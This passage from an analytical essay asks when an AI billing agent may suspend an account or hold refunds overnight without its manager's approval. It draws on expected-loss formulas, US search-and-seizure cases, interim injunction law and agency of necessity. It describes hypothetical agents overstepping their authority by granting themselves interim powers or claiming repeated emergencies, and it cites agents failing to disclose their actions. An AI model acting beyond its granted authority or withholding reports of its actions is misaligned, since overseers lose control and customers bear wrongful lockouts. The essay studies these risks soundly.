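The hardest objection is that the view, read strictly, requires approval even for steps that protect the manager's choice. A completed closure form is a preparatory version of a closure, so the agent would need approval to prepare its request for approval. If closing an account destroyed its records, the agent would also need approval to back them up first, even though the backup would let the manager change her mind.

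Holds raise a deeper problem, because the reason for requiring approval can also be a reason to act before getting it. If the agent waits for the manager's approval while the intruder collects refunds all night, she will still have the right to decide, but the money will be gone and her decision will matter much less. The Louisiana procedure in *Mitchell* addressed the same danger. If Mitchell had sold the refrigerator before the hearing, the store would have lost its claim on it, and a ruling in the store's favour would have been worth less.

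Defenders of the strict view can reply that a rule covers only the kind of effect it names. A rule about closing accounts concerns customers losing their service, and neither a draft in the manager's queue nor a backup kept on the company's own systems takes anything from the customer. Similarly, under agency law, preparing a request is incidental to making it, as buying petrol is incidental to a long drive. The due-process cases have a comparable limit, since *Fuentes* did not require a hearing for losses too small to matter.

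This works well for drafts and backups. Holds are harder because a closure has several effects, including stopping logins and refunds, and it is unclear from the word "closing" which of them the manager cares about. The agent needs approval to hold one refund if the rule covers every effect of a closure, but not if it covers only the loss of service. Merger law has a related problem with companies that start to combine before regulators clear the deal.

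Zhang and colleagues met the same kind of problem when they checked their AI judge against a human one. In one task, a performer asked an agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human judge thought the additions went beyond an instruction to send dates, while the AI judge treated them as harmless context. Both knew exactly what the agent had sent but disagreed about what the instruction covered, so knowing more about the effects would not have settled it. The two judges agreed on authorization in 97 of 100 runs, but each of those tasks already specified which actions were out of bounds, which the manager's instruction does not do.

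The reply also narrows the view it defends. A lesser form of a gated action now needs the same approval only if it produces some of the effect the principal reserved. This rule is easier to defend because it allows drafts, yet still prevents an agent from avoiding approval by choosing a milder command that temporarily does the same thing to the customer. But it depends on a sensible reading of the principal's purpose, so it is less predictable than the strict version. It also still requires approval for a protective step that has the very effect she reserved, as a suspension does. If an agent may suspend an account in an emergency, its authority has to come from the emergency, because the emergency doesn't make the suspension any milder for the customer.

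### The verdict for the billing agent

On this narrower reading, the agent may not suspend the account without approval. A suspension would leave the customer without service until nine, and the manager's rule was probably meant to protect that service. An automatic end time only limits how long the customer goes without it. The agent may fill in the closure request, as long as doing so sends nothing to the customer, and it should send the manager the evidence at once.

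The agent may also hold back suspicious refunds to the new card, since that doesn't affect the customer's service. Blocking every large refund is harder to justify if that also stops refunds the agent has no reason to doubt.

None of this keeps the intruder out of the account. If the login gives access to the customer's private data, or to money that the agent doesn't handle, the intruder could do serious harm to the company or the customer overnight. Under this view, they bear that risk because the manager reserved the decision and left nobody to make it while she slept. She could reduce the risk by naming a colleague who can approve suspensions at night.

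## The view that a reversible version needs less approval

Waiting for the manager to decide has a serious drawback if it leaves a suspected intruder in the account all night. On a more lenient view, she asked to approve closures mainly to avoid losses that nobody can repair. She needs less protection from a mistake that is easy to repair, so the agent should need less approval, or none. The billing agent could then suspend the account at 2 a.m. and tell her in the morning, provided she can easily undo the suspension.

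Some guidance for people who build agents states this view. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends gates before irreversible actions and says that reversible ones generally don't need approval. However, its examples of reversible actions are reading files and searching the web, which make no changes that could be reversed. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for agents that work alongside people, requires approval for actions that are irreversible or potentially harmful, so a suspension could need approval because of its potential harm, even if it is reversible.

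Ghanem (2026), writing about AI in software security in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls reversibility the most important test of how much an agent may do alone, because it "converts an error into a cost". A company can compare that cost with the cost of prevention, which is sometimes higher.

### Acting first or asking first

Suppose an agent can either take a reversible step now or ask the principal first. Asking costs *c*, which includes her time and anything that goes wrong during the wait. If the agent acts without asking, there is a chance *p* that she would have objected. In that case someone tries to undo the step. There is a chance *u* that this works in time, at a cost of *r*. If it fails, the loss is *L*. On average, acting first is cheaper when

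*p* × (*u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *L*) < *c*

Suppose the principal would reject a step one time in ten. Undoing the step costs $5, failing to undo it costs $1,000, and asking first costs $2. If undoing works 98 per cent of the time, an unwanted step costs $24.90 on average. Only one step in ten is unwanted, so acting first costs about $2.50 on average, which is more than asking, and the agent should ask. If undoing works 99.5 per cent of the time, acting first costs about $1 and the agent should act. Acting and asking cost the same when undoing works about 98.5 per cent of the time. If nobody could undo the step, acting first would cost $100 on average, and the agent should ask unless the chance of an objection were below 0.2 per cent.

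Most of the $2.50 comes from the rare cases when undoing fails, so the agent needs a very accurate estimate of *u*. Few companies could say whether their undo button works 98 or 99.5 per cent of the time.

The rule can also set how much approval an action needs. Suppose a night supervisor's quick approval costs $2 and catches nine in ten of the steps the manager would reject, while the manager's review costs $20 and catches all of them. If acting without approval would lose $1 on average, the agent should act alone. If it would lose $10, the supervisor's approval is the cheapest option, at $2 plus an average loss of $1 from the steps the supervisor misses. If it would lose $1,000, the agent should get the manager's review, because the steps the supervisor misses would lose $100 on average.

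This way of choosing between acting and asking long predates language models. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out principles for combining automation with direct control by the user, using a meeting scheduler called LookOut as the example. Mutlu's slides for a design course quote Horvitz's view that the ideal action under uncertainty depends on "expected utility", the average balance of benefits and drawbacks. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that can stay silent, ask, offer help or act. Its calculation includes the burden of undoing mistakes and of interrupting and questioning people.

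The simple formula omits an important loss in the billing case, because lifting a suspension at nine doesn't restore the access the customer lost overnight. If each unwanted suspension causes $30 of irreversible harm, the average cost of acting first rises by $3. With the other figures unchanged, the agent should then ask even if the undo button always works. The formula also counts only cases in which the *manager* would object. If she is happy to lock out a genuine customer, the formula leaves out the customer's loss unless someone adds it.

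The cost of asking matters just as much. Asking might cost two dollars if it interrupts a manager at her desk, but at 2 a.m. the agent may have to wait seven hours while an intruder collects refunds. If the wait adds $50 on average, acting first is cheaper, even with the less reliable undo button and the harm to the customer.

### Small steps that yield information

A small or reversible step can also show whether the full action would be a mistake. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, an article in the payments newsletter Base Layer, calls this approach "Progressive Commitment". The agent takes a low-stakes step, learns from the result, and goes further only if the evidence is good enough.

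In the article's main example, an agent pays workers in USDC, a digital currency that runs on several blockchains. The agent has the right address but picks the wrong blockchain, where the recipient can't reach the money. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list, and a simulation correctly predicts that the transfer will go through. Once it does, nobody can reverse it. A tiny test payment could have exposed the mistake if the agent had waited for the recipient to confirm through a separate, trusted channel that the money had arrived.

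Suppose a $10,000 payment has a 5 per cent chance of being sent on the wrong blockchain. Paying at once loses $500 on average. A $1 test that catches 95 per cent of these mistakes cuts the average loss to about $26, including the dollar, and one that catches only half cuts it to $251. According to the article, a test that passes when the real payment would fail is worse than no test, because it creates false confidence.

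The test payment is irreversible, but it is safe because it is small, so this argument supports partial steps as much as reversible ones. But small steps can add up. The article also describes an agent that makes thousands of tiny payments, each below the spending limit, for data it can't check. An agent that takes small steps therefore needs a limit on their total and some way to check each result before taking the next step.

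Economists use the term "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who published separately in 1974. The classic example is a decision about whether to build on wild land. Someone who builds now can't restore the land if she later learns it was worth more wild, but if she waits she can still build. Waiting can therefore be right even when building looks profitable on average. This value exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the manager will know no more about the customer at nine than the agent knows at two, keeping the decision open has no quasi-option value.

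*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value, which measures what learning adds if one waits, from Dixit and Pindyck's measure of the net value of waiting. The billing company would need the net figure, because fraud during the night could cost more than the information is worth.

This reasoning clearly favours suspending the account over closing it, since the manager can still choose either outcome in the morning. But the agent was never free to close the account, so it is choosing between suspending it and waiting, which also leaves both outcomes open. Tang and colleagues similarly value staying silent partly for the chance to observe more and act later. Some refunds may be gone for good by nine if the agent waits, and a genuine customer may miss payroll if it suspends the account. Option value therefore supports the suspension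 only if the losses it prevents are harder to repair than the losses it causes.

### Stops, seizures and arrests

American search and seizure law has long distinguished between greater and lesser intrusions. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To arrest someone, police need probable cause, which roughly means facts that would lead a cautious person to believe the suspect has committed an offence.

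In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed police to make a limited search on less evidence than a full one requires. In Cleveland in 1963, Detective Martin McFadden watched two men walk past the same shop window and peer in, about a dozen times between them. He suspected they were planning a robbery and might have a gun. When he asked for their names, they mumbled something, so he took hold of John Terry, patted down his clothes and found a pistol.

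Supporters of the police argued that officers need a graduated set of responses, depending on how much they know. The Court partly agreed. An officer who reasonably believes that someone is armed and dangerous may pat that person down for weapons, even without probable cause for an arrest. The officer must have specific reasons, not just a hunch, and the search must go no further than its purpose requires. But the Court held that the Fourth Amendment still applies when police stop short of a "technical arrest".

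The U.S. Supreme Court relaxed a different requirement in *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001). Tera McArthur asked two police officers to stand by while she removed her belongings from the trailer she shared with her husband, Charles. On her way out, she told them that he had hidden drugs under the couch. Charles refused to let them search. One officer went to get a warrant, and for about two hours the other kept Charles from going back in alone. The police then found a pipe and less than 2.5 grams of marijuana.

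The Court upheld the restriction by eight votes to one, for four reasons taken together. The police had probable cause, and they had good reason to fear that Charles would destroy the drugs. They neither searched the trailer nor arrested him before the warrant arrived, and they kept him out only as long as they needed to get it. Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the offence too minor to justify keeping a man out of his home.

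McFadden had less evidence than an arrest requires. The officers in *McArthur* had enough evidence for a warrant but not yet a judge's approval, and the restriction lasted only while they sought it. If the billing agent suspended the account while trying to reach the manager, it would also be acting before approval, but on evidence closer to McFadden's. Neither case on its own would support relaxing both the evidence and approval requirements for something as intrusive as a seven-hour suspension.

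### When a lesser seizure becomes too much

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Dunaway v. New York* (1979) is an example of police stretching the lesser power. Rochester detectives investigating a killing at a pizza parlour had a tip about a teenager, Irving Dunaway, but not enough evidence for a warrant. They took him from a neighbour's house to the police station and questioned him. They didn't tell him he was under arrest, but they would have held him if he had tried to leave.

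New York argued that this wasn't an arrest, so reasonable suspicion was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two, because what happened to Dunaway was almost indistinguishable from an arrest, whatever the police called it. An exception that covered it would "threaten to swallow the general rule". The Court ruled the same way in *Hayes v. Florida* (1985), where police had taken a suspect to the station for fingerprinting without probable cause or a judge's authorization.

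A seizure that begins lawfully can also become unlawful by lasting too long. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Place* (1983), federal drug agents met Raymond Place at LaGuardia Airport in New York. Acting on a report from officers in Miami, they took his two suitcases to another airport for a trained dog to sniff. Place argued that there are no degrees of taking property, because an owner either has his bag or doesn't. The Court disagreed and said police may briefly detain luggage on reasonable suspicion. But it held that detaining Place's bags for 90 minutes was too long. The agents knew when his flight would land and could have had a dog waiting. They also didn't accurately tell him where they were taking the bags, how long they might keep them or how he would get them back.

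McArthur stayed out of his home for longer than Place was without his bags before the dog sniffed them, so duration alone doesn't explain the different results. The Court in *Place* declined to set a fixed limit because police need to adapt to the situation. In *McArthur*, it attributed the different results to the disruption to Place's travel and the agents' lack of diligence. A seizure's purpose also limits its length. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an officer who had finished dealing with a traffic offence could not extend the stop by seven or eight minutes to bring a drug dog round the car.

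By analogy, a 9 a.m. end time isn't enough to justify the suspension. If the manager answers at 3 a.m., the agent has no reason to keep the customer out until 9. If a night supervisor could have decided at 2:15, the agent should have called the supervisor. The agent should also tell the customer how to regain access, without giving an intruder a way back in.

### Putting a price on control

The expected-loss formula leaves out the manager's wish to decide for herself. One remedy is to add a cost, *k*, every time the agent acts without asking. In the example with the 99.5 per cent undo button, acting first costs $1 and asking costs $2, so the agent should ask once *k* exceeds about $1, even though the manager would approve the step nine times in ten. If she minds only when she would have said no, *k* applies to one step in ten and has to exceed about $10 to change the answer. Applying *k*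 every time fits better with the strict view that exceeding one's authority is a failure even when the principal would have agreed.

Under either version, the agent can still override her if enough money is at stake. If *k* is $20 and waiting costs $52, the agent should act. That may be sensible in an emergency, but it puts a dollar value on her instruction and lets the agent decide for her when breaking it is worth the money.

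Tang and colleagues avoid this by treating authorization as a limit on the agent's options. Their agent first rules out every action it has no permission to take, and only then compares the advantages and disadvantages of the rest. If it doesn't know whether it has permission, it may ask but may not act on the outside world. It can't infer permission from people's behaviour, because only verified consent, withdrawal or a change of scope alters the record of what it may do. Under this approach, a manager who has never complained about an earlier suspension has not authorized tonight's.

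They also rule out an action if the chance of a severe loss is too high, however small the average loss. With the 99.5 per cent undo button, acting first has a one in 2,000 chance of costing $1,000. A company that accepts at most a one in 10,000 chance of such a loss would rule out acting first, even though it costs $1 on average.

The expected-loss rule can help an agent choose among the actions it is allowed to take, but an action's lower expected loss doesn't authorize the agent to take it. If the manager's rule about closing also covers suspending, the agent can use the expected-loss rule only to decide whether to wake her.

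### Who grants the lesser power

A related objection applies to the police cases. In *Terry*, the Court, not McFadden, defined every officer's power to pat people down, and judges can review how officers use it. Even so, Justice Douglas dissented because the decision gave police more power to seize people than a judge had to authorize a seizure. He thought only the people, through a constitutional amendment, should make such a change. A billing agent would be in a similar position to the police if it could suspend a customer on evidence the manager herself would have found too weak.

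In *Dunaway*, the Court also said it didn't want officers to weigh the interests in each case themselves, because they have limited time and expertise and their job is to catch criminals. Justice White agreed that balancing is the basis of the law, but thought that most of it should happen in advance, for whole categories of conduct. An agent that estimates *p* and *u* at 2 a.m. is doing the kind of balancing the Court distrusted. If its task is to stop fraud, it may also underestimate how often the manager would object.

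Defenders of the view can accept this and have someone else define the categories. Ghanem would let agents take reversible actions with limited consequences inside an "envelope" that a named, accountable person sets beforehand. Someone can stop the agent while it works, and people check a sample of its actions afterwards. For example, an agent could block a suspicious source of network traffic if the block expires automatically. It would need approval each time it disconnected a working server from the network, unless the company had tested automatic restoration. Only people may change the envelope. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly recommends that policy define which actions count as high-impact for particular tools, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request.

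Setting limits in advance also helps with repeated mistakes. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* argues that companies can't budget for an agent's errors as easily as they do for fraud, because budgeting works best when losses are independent and average out, and an agent can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. If a software fault made a thousand ordinary logins look foreign, each suspension might pass the expected-loss test while the company locked out a thousand customers. A cap on suspensions per night would stop this, but an agent that looks at one account at a time has no reason to impose one.

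### What the agent may do before nine

The billing agent can both act and ask, although the formula treats these as alternatives. It should message the manager straight away, since an early answer would shorten any suspension. It should also hold refunds to the new card, which even the strict view allows, because that would prevent most of the loss from waiting.

A suspension then has to be worth its cost, given the harm that remains. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the customer is genuine, the manager would object to a suspension only in that case, and a night without service would cost a genuine customer $200. Suspending the account then costs $60 on average, even if lifting the suspension works perfectly. If an intruder could see only old invoices, the agent should leave the account open. If the account contains employees' bank details that an intruder could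 use to do $2,000 of damage, leaving it open costs $1,400 on average, and the agent should suspend it until the manager answers, or until nine at the latest.

This view differs from the strict one in the second case, where the strict view would have the agent leave the account open despite the $1,400. The calculation depends on the agent's guess of 30 per cent, although here the guess could be badly wrong without changing the answer. It also assumes that the manager's rule doesn't already cover suspensions. If the rule does cover them, the $1,400 is a good reason to keep ringing her, or to call anyone else with the authority to suspend the account.

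## The view that provisional action needs a permission of its own

The strict view can leave nobody able to keep an intruder out overnight, but the lenient view lets the agent use a power it was never given. On the third view, the agent needs a separate permission, with its own conditions, to suspend an account, because the manager's rule covers only closing accounts.

Hardly anyone has argued for this view for AI agents, although Ghanem's "envelope" of actions approved in advance comes close. Courts have long required a separate permission for provisional action. An interim injunction, which restrains someone until a trial, has its own tests, time limits and penalties for misuse. These rules show what a separate permission for AI agents might contain.

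### A different question from the final one

To decide whether to close the account, the manager mainly has to find out whether the customer is a fraudster. Nobody can find that out at 2 a.m., so the question for the agent is who should bear the risk until somebody does. The customer runs payroll at six, which isn't evidence about fraud but matters a great deal to whether the company should suspend the account tonight.

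Because the questions differ, a person can hold either power without the other. A guard may be allowed to hold a visitor's bag at the door but not to confiscate it. A clerk who may close accounts on thirty days' notice has no power to suspend one tonight, even though a night's suspension is much shorter than a closure. The notice period protects the customer, and an immediate suspension removes that protection.

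### How courts decide before a trial

The English test comes from the House of Lords' decision in *American Cyanamid Co v Ethicon Ltd* (1975). Cyanamid had a patent on an absorbable surgical stitch, which by 1973 had about 15 per cent of the British market for such stitches. Ethicon, which supplied 80 per cent, was about to launch a similar product. Cyanamid asked for an order stopping the launch until trial, which might be two or three years away. A judge granted the order, but the Court of Appeal reversed him after an eight-day hearing because it was not persuaded by the written evidence that the patent covered Ethicon's stitch.

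Lord Diplock held that the Court of Appeal should not have tried to decide the case on untested evidence. He set out a different sequence:

1. The court asks whether there is a serious question to be tried. The applicant need not show that it will probably win.
2. It supposes that the applicant will win. If damages would make up for the applicant's losses before trial, and the other side could pay them, the court should normally refuse the order, however strong the claim.
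3. Otherwise, it supposes that the other side will win. If the applicant could adequately compensate it for having been restrained, that possible loss is no reason to refuse.
4. If there is doubt about compensation on either side, the court weighs the "balance of convenience", which includes how much of each side's loss money could not repair.
5. If those losses are similar, the court may consider whose case is stronger, but only where undisputed evidence shows a clear difference.

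The questions about compensation fit the billing case well. The company loses only money from false refunds, but it is unlikely to recover damages from an intruder it can't identify. A genuine customer may also lose mostly money from a suspension, and the company can compensate them. This favours a suspension, provided the company has promised to pay.

It is often hard to say whether money would be enough. Hill (2025), in *Commercial Injunction*, collects recent English judgments on the test. In one patent dispute, the Court of Appeal said damages can be adequate without being a perfect remedy. When the case returned to that court, one judge thought damages would be adequate for the patent's owners and two disagreed. A billing agent would face similar doubt about a customer who misses payroll, since a credit can cover bank charges but may not repair the customer's relations with unpaid staff.

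American federal courts require more. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), environmental groups argued that the Navy should have prepared an environmental impact statement before training with sonar off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. A lower court ordered the Navy, among other things, to shut down the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. An appeals court upheld the order on the ground that irreparable harm was possible.

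The Supreme Court held that applicants must show that irreparable harm is likely without the order, not merely possible. They must also show that they are likely to win, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order serves the public interest. *A Mild Winter* (2013), a law review article, notes that the Court had not endorsed this four-part test before. The Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged because the need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the groups' interests. Justice Ginsburg preferred a sliding scale, on which a very strong case could make up for a lower likelihood of harm.

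A foreign login always makes fraud possible, so an agent that could act on the mere possibility of fraud would suspend many travellers' accounts. A sliding scale would also be hard to supervise, because an agent that fell short on one condition could usually claim to make up for it on another. Fixed minimum conditions are cruder, but the manager can check in the morning whether the agent met them.

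*Winter* also shows that an interim power can reach further than the final one. The groups' underlying claim was that the Navy had to write a report, not that it had to stop using sonar. The interim order therefore restricted training that a final victory might have left unrestricted, and the Court counted this against the order.

### Keeping things as they are

Lord Diplock thought it prudent to preserve the status quo when other factors are evenly balanced. Stopping someone from starting something new only postpones it, while interrupting an established business may force its owner to build it up again. Ethicon had not yet launched its stitch, so the order would not close any factories or put anyone out of work.

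By this reasoning, the billing agent can more easily justify holding refunds to the new card than suspending the account. The hold postpones a payment that hasn't been made yet, while the suspension interrupts a service the customer may have used every day for years. Either step protects the balance from refunds, but the hold also keeps the account working.

Courts look at what an order does as well as how it is worded. Orders to do something usually carry a greater risk of injustice than orders to refrain. But Hill reports a 2025 case in which the order would have required a company to help move disputed money into escrow, where a neutral party holds it. The judge treated this as closer to a prohibition because it kept things as they were. In a Malaysian case from 1978, an order barred a dismissed estate worker from occupying his home on the estate. The court recognised that this prohibition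 in effect required him to move out. An agent could similarly describe a suspension as merely declining new logins, but the customer would still lose a service that was working the day before.

### Safeguards against a hasty order

Arbitrators, who decide disputes privately by agreement of the parties, can also make interim orders. The UNCITRAL (2008) Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration is a United Nations text that countries can adopt as law. Under Article 17, arbitrators may order a party to keep or restore the status quo, avoid harming the proceedings, or preserve assets or evidence. The applicant must show a reasonable possibility of winning, and the arbitrators' finding on this doesn't bind them later.

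Orders made before the other side has heard about them caused the most disagreement. *Status Report* (Drahozal, 2005) described a working group still divided over whether to allow them at all. The version adopted in 2006 allows them as "preliminary orders" under tight conditions. American federal courts have an equivalent, the temporary restraining order. Its conditions are in Rule 65, which the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* reproduces.

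| Safeguard | UNCITRAL preliminary order | Rule 65 order without notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Likely, beyond adequate repair by damages, and substantially greater than the harm to the other side | Immediate and irreparable, as sworn facts clearly show |
| Reason for not giving notice | Warning the other side could defeat the purpose | The harm would come before the other side could be heard; the applicant's lawyer must certify any attempts to give notice |
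| Hearing afterwards | Arbitrators notify everyone immediately and hear the other side as soon as practicable | The court holds a hearing as early as possible; the other side can ask to end the order on two days' notice |
| Expiry | 20 days | At most 14 days, unless the court extends it for good cause or the other side agrees |
| Security | Applicant provides it unless the arbitrators find it inappropriate or unnecessary | Applicant provides an amount the court considers proper; the federal government is exempt |
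| If the order was wrong | Applicant is liable for the costs and damages it caused | The security covers costs and damages from a wrongful order |

Two other rules in the Model Law would also be useful in an agent's permission. An applicant for a preliminary order must disclose everything likely to be relevant, including facts that hurt its own case. The billing agent should therefore tell the manager if the customer mentioned a holiday to the support desk last week. Arbitrators may also relax the tests for harm and likely success when an order only preserves evidence. By analogy, the agent could save the login records without meeting the conditions for a suspension.

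Applicants who must post security and accept liability are more careful, because they pay for their own mistakes. An AI agent can't pay, so this safeguard works only if the company commits to compensating customers the agent wrongly suspends. Otherwise the suspensions protect the company while genuine customers bear the cost of the agent's errors.

### Nobody grants the order to himself

The comparison with courts fails because a party who wants interim relief may not grant it to itself. Under the Model Law, arbitrators grant interim measures "at the request of a party". A judge has to read the sworn facts before granting a restraining order, however urgent the request. A billing agent that suspended the account on its own judgment would be granting itself interim relief.

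Giving the agent Lord Diplock's questions would not solve this, because even if it applied them carefully, it would still be ruling on its own request, with no one to argue for the customer. A night supervisor could decide instead, or a separate approval program could do so after checking the account records itself rather than relying on the agent's summary.

The manager could instead write a permission in advance that covers certain cases. Unlike a judge, who hears about the particular dispute, she would be approving suspensions of customers she hasn't thought about. She can partly make up for this with conditions the agent can check, such as a login from a new country within an hour of a new card. A condition like "suspend if the risk seems serious" would leave the whole decision to the agent.

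### When someone may act first

Agency law allows a human agent to act without approval in some emergencies. The best-known American statement of the rule is section 47 of the American Law Institute's 1958 restatement. The Lumen Learning business-law textbook gives much the same rule. If unforeseen circumstances arise and the agent cannot practicably reach the principal, the agent may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent substantial loss to the principal, even if the act would normally need specific permission.

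The older cases often involve cargo. According to Chest of Books' *Extent Of Agent's Authority Part 5*, a factor, who sells goods for someone else, may sell below the price he was ordered to charge if the goods are perishable and waiting would cause a greater loss. *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* traces the English doctrine to ship's masters who needed money in foreign ports and could not get instructions from the owners in time. Putney, in *Section 52 Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, adds that this unusual authority ends when the emergency does.

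Some American states go further. Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) lets an agent disobey instructions when this is "clearly for the interest" of the principal and there isn't enough time to communicate. Under that wording, even an explicit ban on suspensions might not bind the agent.

Applied to the billing agent, the ordinary rule leaves three doubts:

- The manager may be reachable. She is asleep, but her phone can ring.
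- Fraud at night is hardly unforeseen for a company that runs a billing agent all night.
- The rule protects the principal from loss. It gives the agent no general power to protect customers, although a leak of their data could also cost the company a great deal.

Brazil's constitution gives the president a comparable power to act before the legislature approves. In important and urgent cases, the president can issue a "provisional measure", which has the force of law immediately. In 2020, for example, the president used one to delay the application of a new data protection law. *Provisional Measure* (Morgado and Anciães, 2012) analyses urgency and relevance as the requirements for issuing one.

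The president must send the measure to Congress at once. It lasts up to 60 days, can be renewed once for another 60, and then lapses unless Congress has approved it. It may not cover certain subjects, including political rights, criminal law, the budget and private property. The president also may not use such a measure on a matter in a bill that Congress has passed and sent for signature.

Several of these limits would suit a billing agent. If the manager had not replied by nine, the suspension would end, so the agent could not treat her silence as consent. The company could also bar the agent from suspending some accounts even temporarily, such as those of hospitals. If the manager had already decided about a customer, the agent could not use its interim power to delay or replace her decision.

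The emergency rule and the Brazilian power both let people act without asking first, but only under authority that common law or a constitution has already granted. Someone else can judge afterwards whether they used that authority properly.

### Looking, asking and disclosing

A permission to suspend doesn't settle how sure the agent must be of the facts. Zhao and colleagues address this with a standard they call "look-or-ask", which they apply to Sophia Silva's reservation. It starts from the claims that an act rests on. For instance, a request to delete a folder because "it is empty" rests on the claim that the folder contains nothing.

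Let *C* be all the claims behind an act, and let *E* be the set of situations consistent with everything the agent has observed. The act is licensed if every claim in *C* meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- **Settled:** the claim is true in every situation in *E*. A complete listing that shows no files settles that the folder is empty.
- **Resolved:** the agent has told the user that the claim is in doubt, and the user has decided it in favour of the act or authorized the act as it stands.
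- **Disclosed:** the agent tells the user about the claim while someone can still undo the act.

If even one claim meets none of these conditions, the act is unlicensed, however likely the claim is to be true. Under the expected-loss rule, by contrast, an agent could act if a mistake were unlikely or minor enough. What the agent can establish also depends on its tools. For example, a search that returns only the first matching record can't show that there is only one.

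Before suspending an account, the agent can confirm some facts from the records, such as that the card is new and the login came from abroad, but it can't confirm that the person using the account is an intruder. Asking through the account wouldn't settle this, since an intruder might answer, but the agent could call a phone number that was on file before the suspicious login.

Disclosure is only a partial answer when nobody is available to respond. If the agent messages the manager at 2 a.m. and she reads it at nine, she has lost the chance to object to the first seven hours of the action. Disclosure works better when the action has no effect until she has had a chance to read about it, as with a queued email. The agent also has to disclose what it did, and in Zhao and colleagues' one test of reversible acts, many agents often failed to do so.

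Advance permission can fill this gap. If the manager has written that the agent may suspend accounts showing a certain pattern, knowing that some of the customers will be genuine, she has arguably resolved the doubt by authorizing suspension on the pattern alone. She has not resolved it if she believed that the pattern proves fraud, because nobody told her this was uncertain.

### Emergencies everywhere

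An obvious objection is that an agent with emergency powers will keep finding emergencies. If its task is to stop fraud, it may see every odd login as a reason to act.

Courts have faced this problem with human agents and have often rejected the agent's claim of an emergency. LawTeacher's *An agency may arise by necessity contract law essay* describes two English examples. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather delayed a cargo of tomatoes bound for London. The railway sold them without asking the owner and lost because it could have contacted him. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), a London firm could not reach a client during the First World War and sold his furs. The furs were rising in value and the client was willing to wait, so the court found neither necessity nor good faith.

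The Arkansas courts (1923) also limited emergency authority. When a worker is injured far from his employer and needs urgent help, the person in charge may act on the employer's behalf. The court refused to extend this to a foreman who hired an undertaker after a worker had died. The foreman may have acted decently, but the employer did not have to pay unless it later adopted his decision.

These cases suggest an answer to part of the objection. A real emergency is a situation the principal's instructions don't cover, and she can extend them once she knows about it. After the first night of suspected fraud, the manager should either give the agent the power to suspend or refuse it. If the agent claims the same emergency every week, it is setting a policy that she should decide.

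But the human cases came to court because someone lost money and sued. A customer locked out for seven hours will probably complain or leave rather than sue. The company therefore needs someone other than the agent to check each suspension against the account records. If a third of them turn out to be unjustified, the manager can narrow or withdraw the agent's power to suspend accounts.

Clear conditions also create a risk, because other people can learn them. A competitor could get the agent to lock a customer out by stealing the customer's password, logging in from abroad and adding a card. Requiring a sign of actual loss, such as a request for a refund to the new card, makes this a little harder. Giving the real customer a quick way back in helps more, because it limits what the competitor gains.

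### A checklist for the billing agent

These rules suggest the following conditions for a provisional step:

1. Someone with authority has granted the power to take this step, and has not already decided the case.
2. Specific facts show that serious harm is likely before anyone with authority can answer.
3. Nobody could adequately repair that harm afterwards, and it clearly outweighs the harm to the person affected.
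4. The agent has tried to reach the approver and anyone else who could decide.
5. No milder step would prevent the harm.
6. The step ends at a fixed time, or earlier if the danger passes or the approver says so. The agent may not renew it.
7. The agent immediately tells the approver and the person affected, and includes the facts against acting.
8. Someone can undo the step, and the company will pay for the harm if it was a mistake.

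The agent may hold refunds to the new card, as under the other two views, because issuing refunds is already its job. It should tell both the manager and the customer about the hold.

The suspension fails the first condition because the manager has said nothing about suspending accounts. Only emergency authority could permit it. If the intruder can see only old invoices, the refund hold has dealt with most of the danger and there is no emergency. If the account contains employees' bank details, the case for an emergency is stronger, because their disclosure can't be undone. Even then, the agent should call the manager and the night supervisor before relying on emergency authority, which the law grants to people, and only sparingly.

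The result is clearer if the manager has prepared for this situation. Suppose she has written that the agent may suspend an account holding bank details if a foreign login, a new card and a refund request to that card all occur within an hour, and nobody on call answers within fifteen minutes. At 2 a.m. the agent holds the refunds and starts calling the on-call staff. At 2:15, with no answer, it suspends the account and sends recovery instructions to the phone number the customer registered before the login. If the customer proves her identity at three, she gets her account back then. Otherwise access returns at nine unless the manager decides to keep the account suspended.

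## Whether an action called reversible can be undone

The checklist for a provisional step includes the condition that someone can undo it, and the lenient view relies on that condition much more than the strict view does. The two views disagree partly about what "reversible" means, since a second command can cancel the first without removing its effects.

### Relative reachability

In the late 2010s, researchers tried to measure reversibility for agents that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted such agents to avoid damage that nobody had thought to forbid, such as a robot breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of banning irreversible actions, because some tasks require them. An agent making an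 omelette, for example, has to break eggs. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

The penalty compares the state the agent has brought about, *s*, with a baseline state, *b*, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. For any state *x*, the reachability *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In between, it shrinks with distance. With a discount of 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state two steps away has 0.81. Relative reachability is the average loss over all *N* states:

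*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

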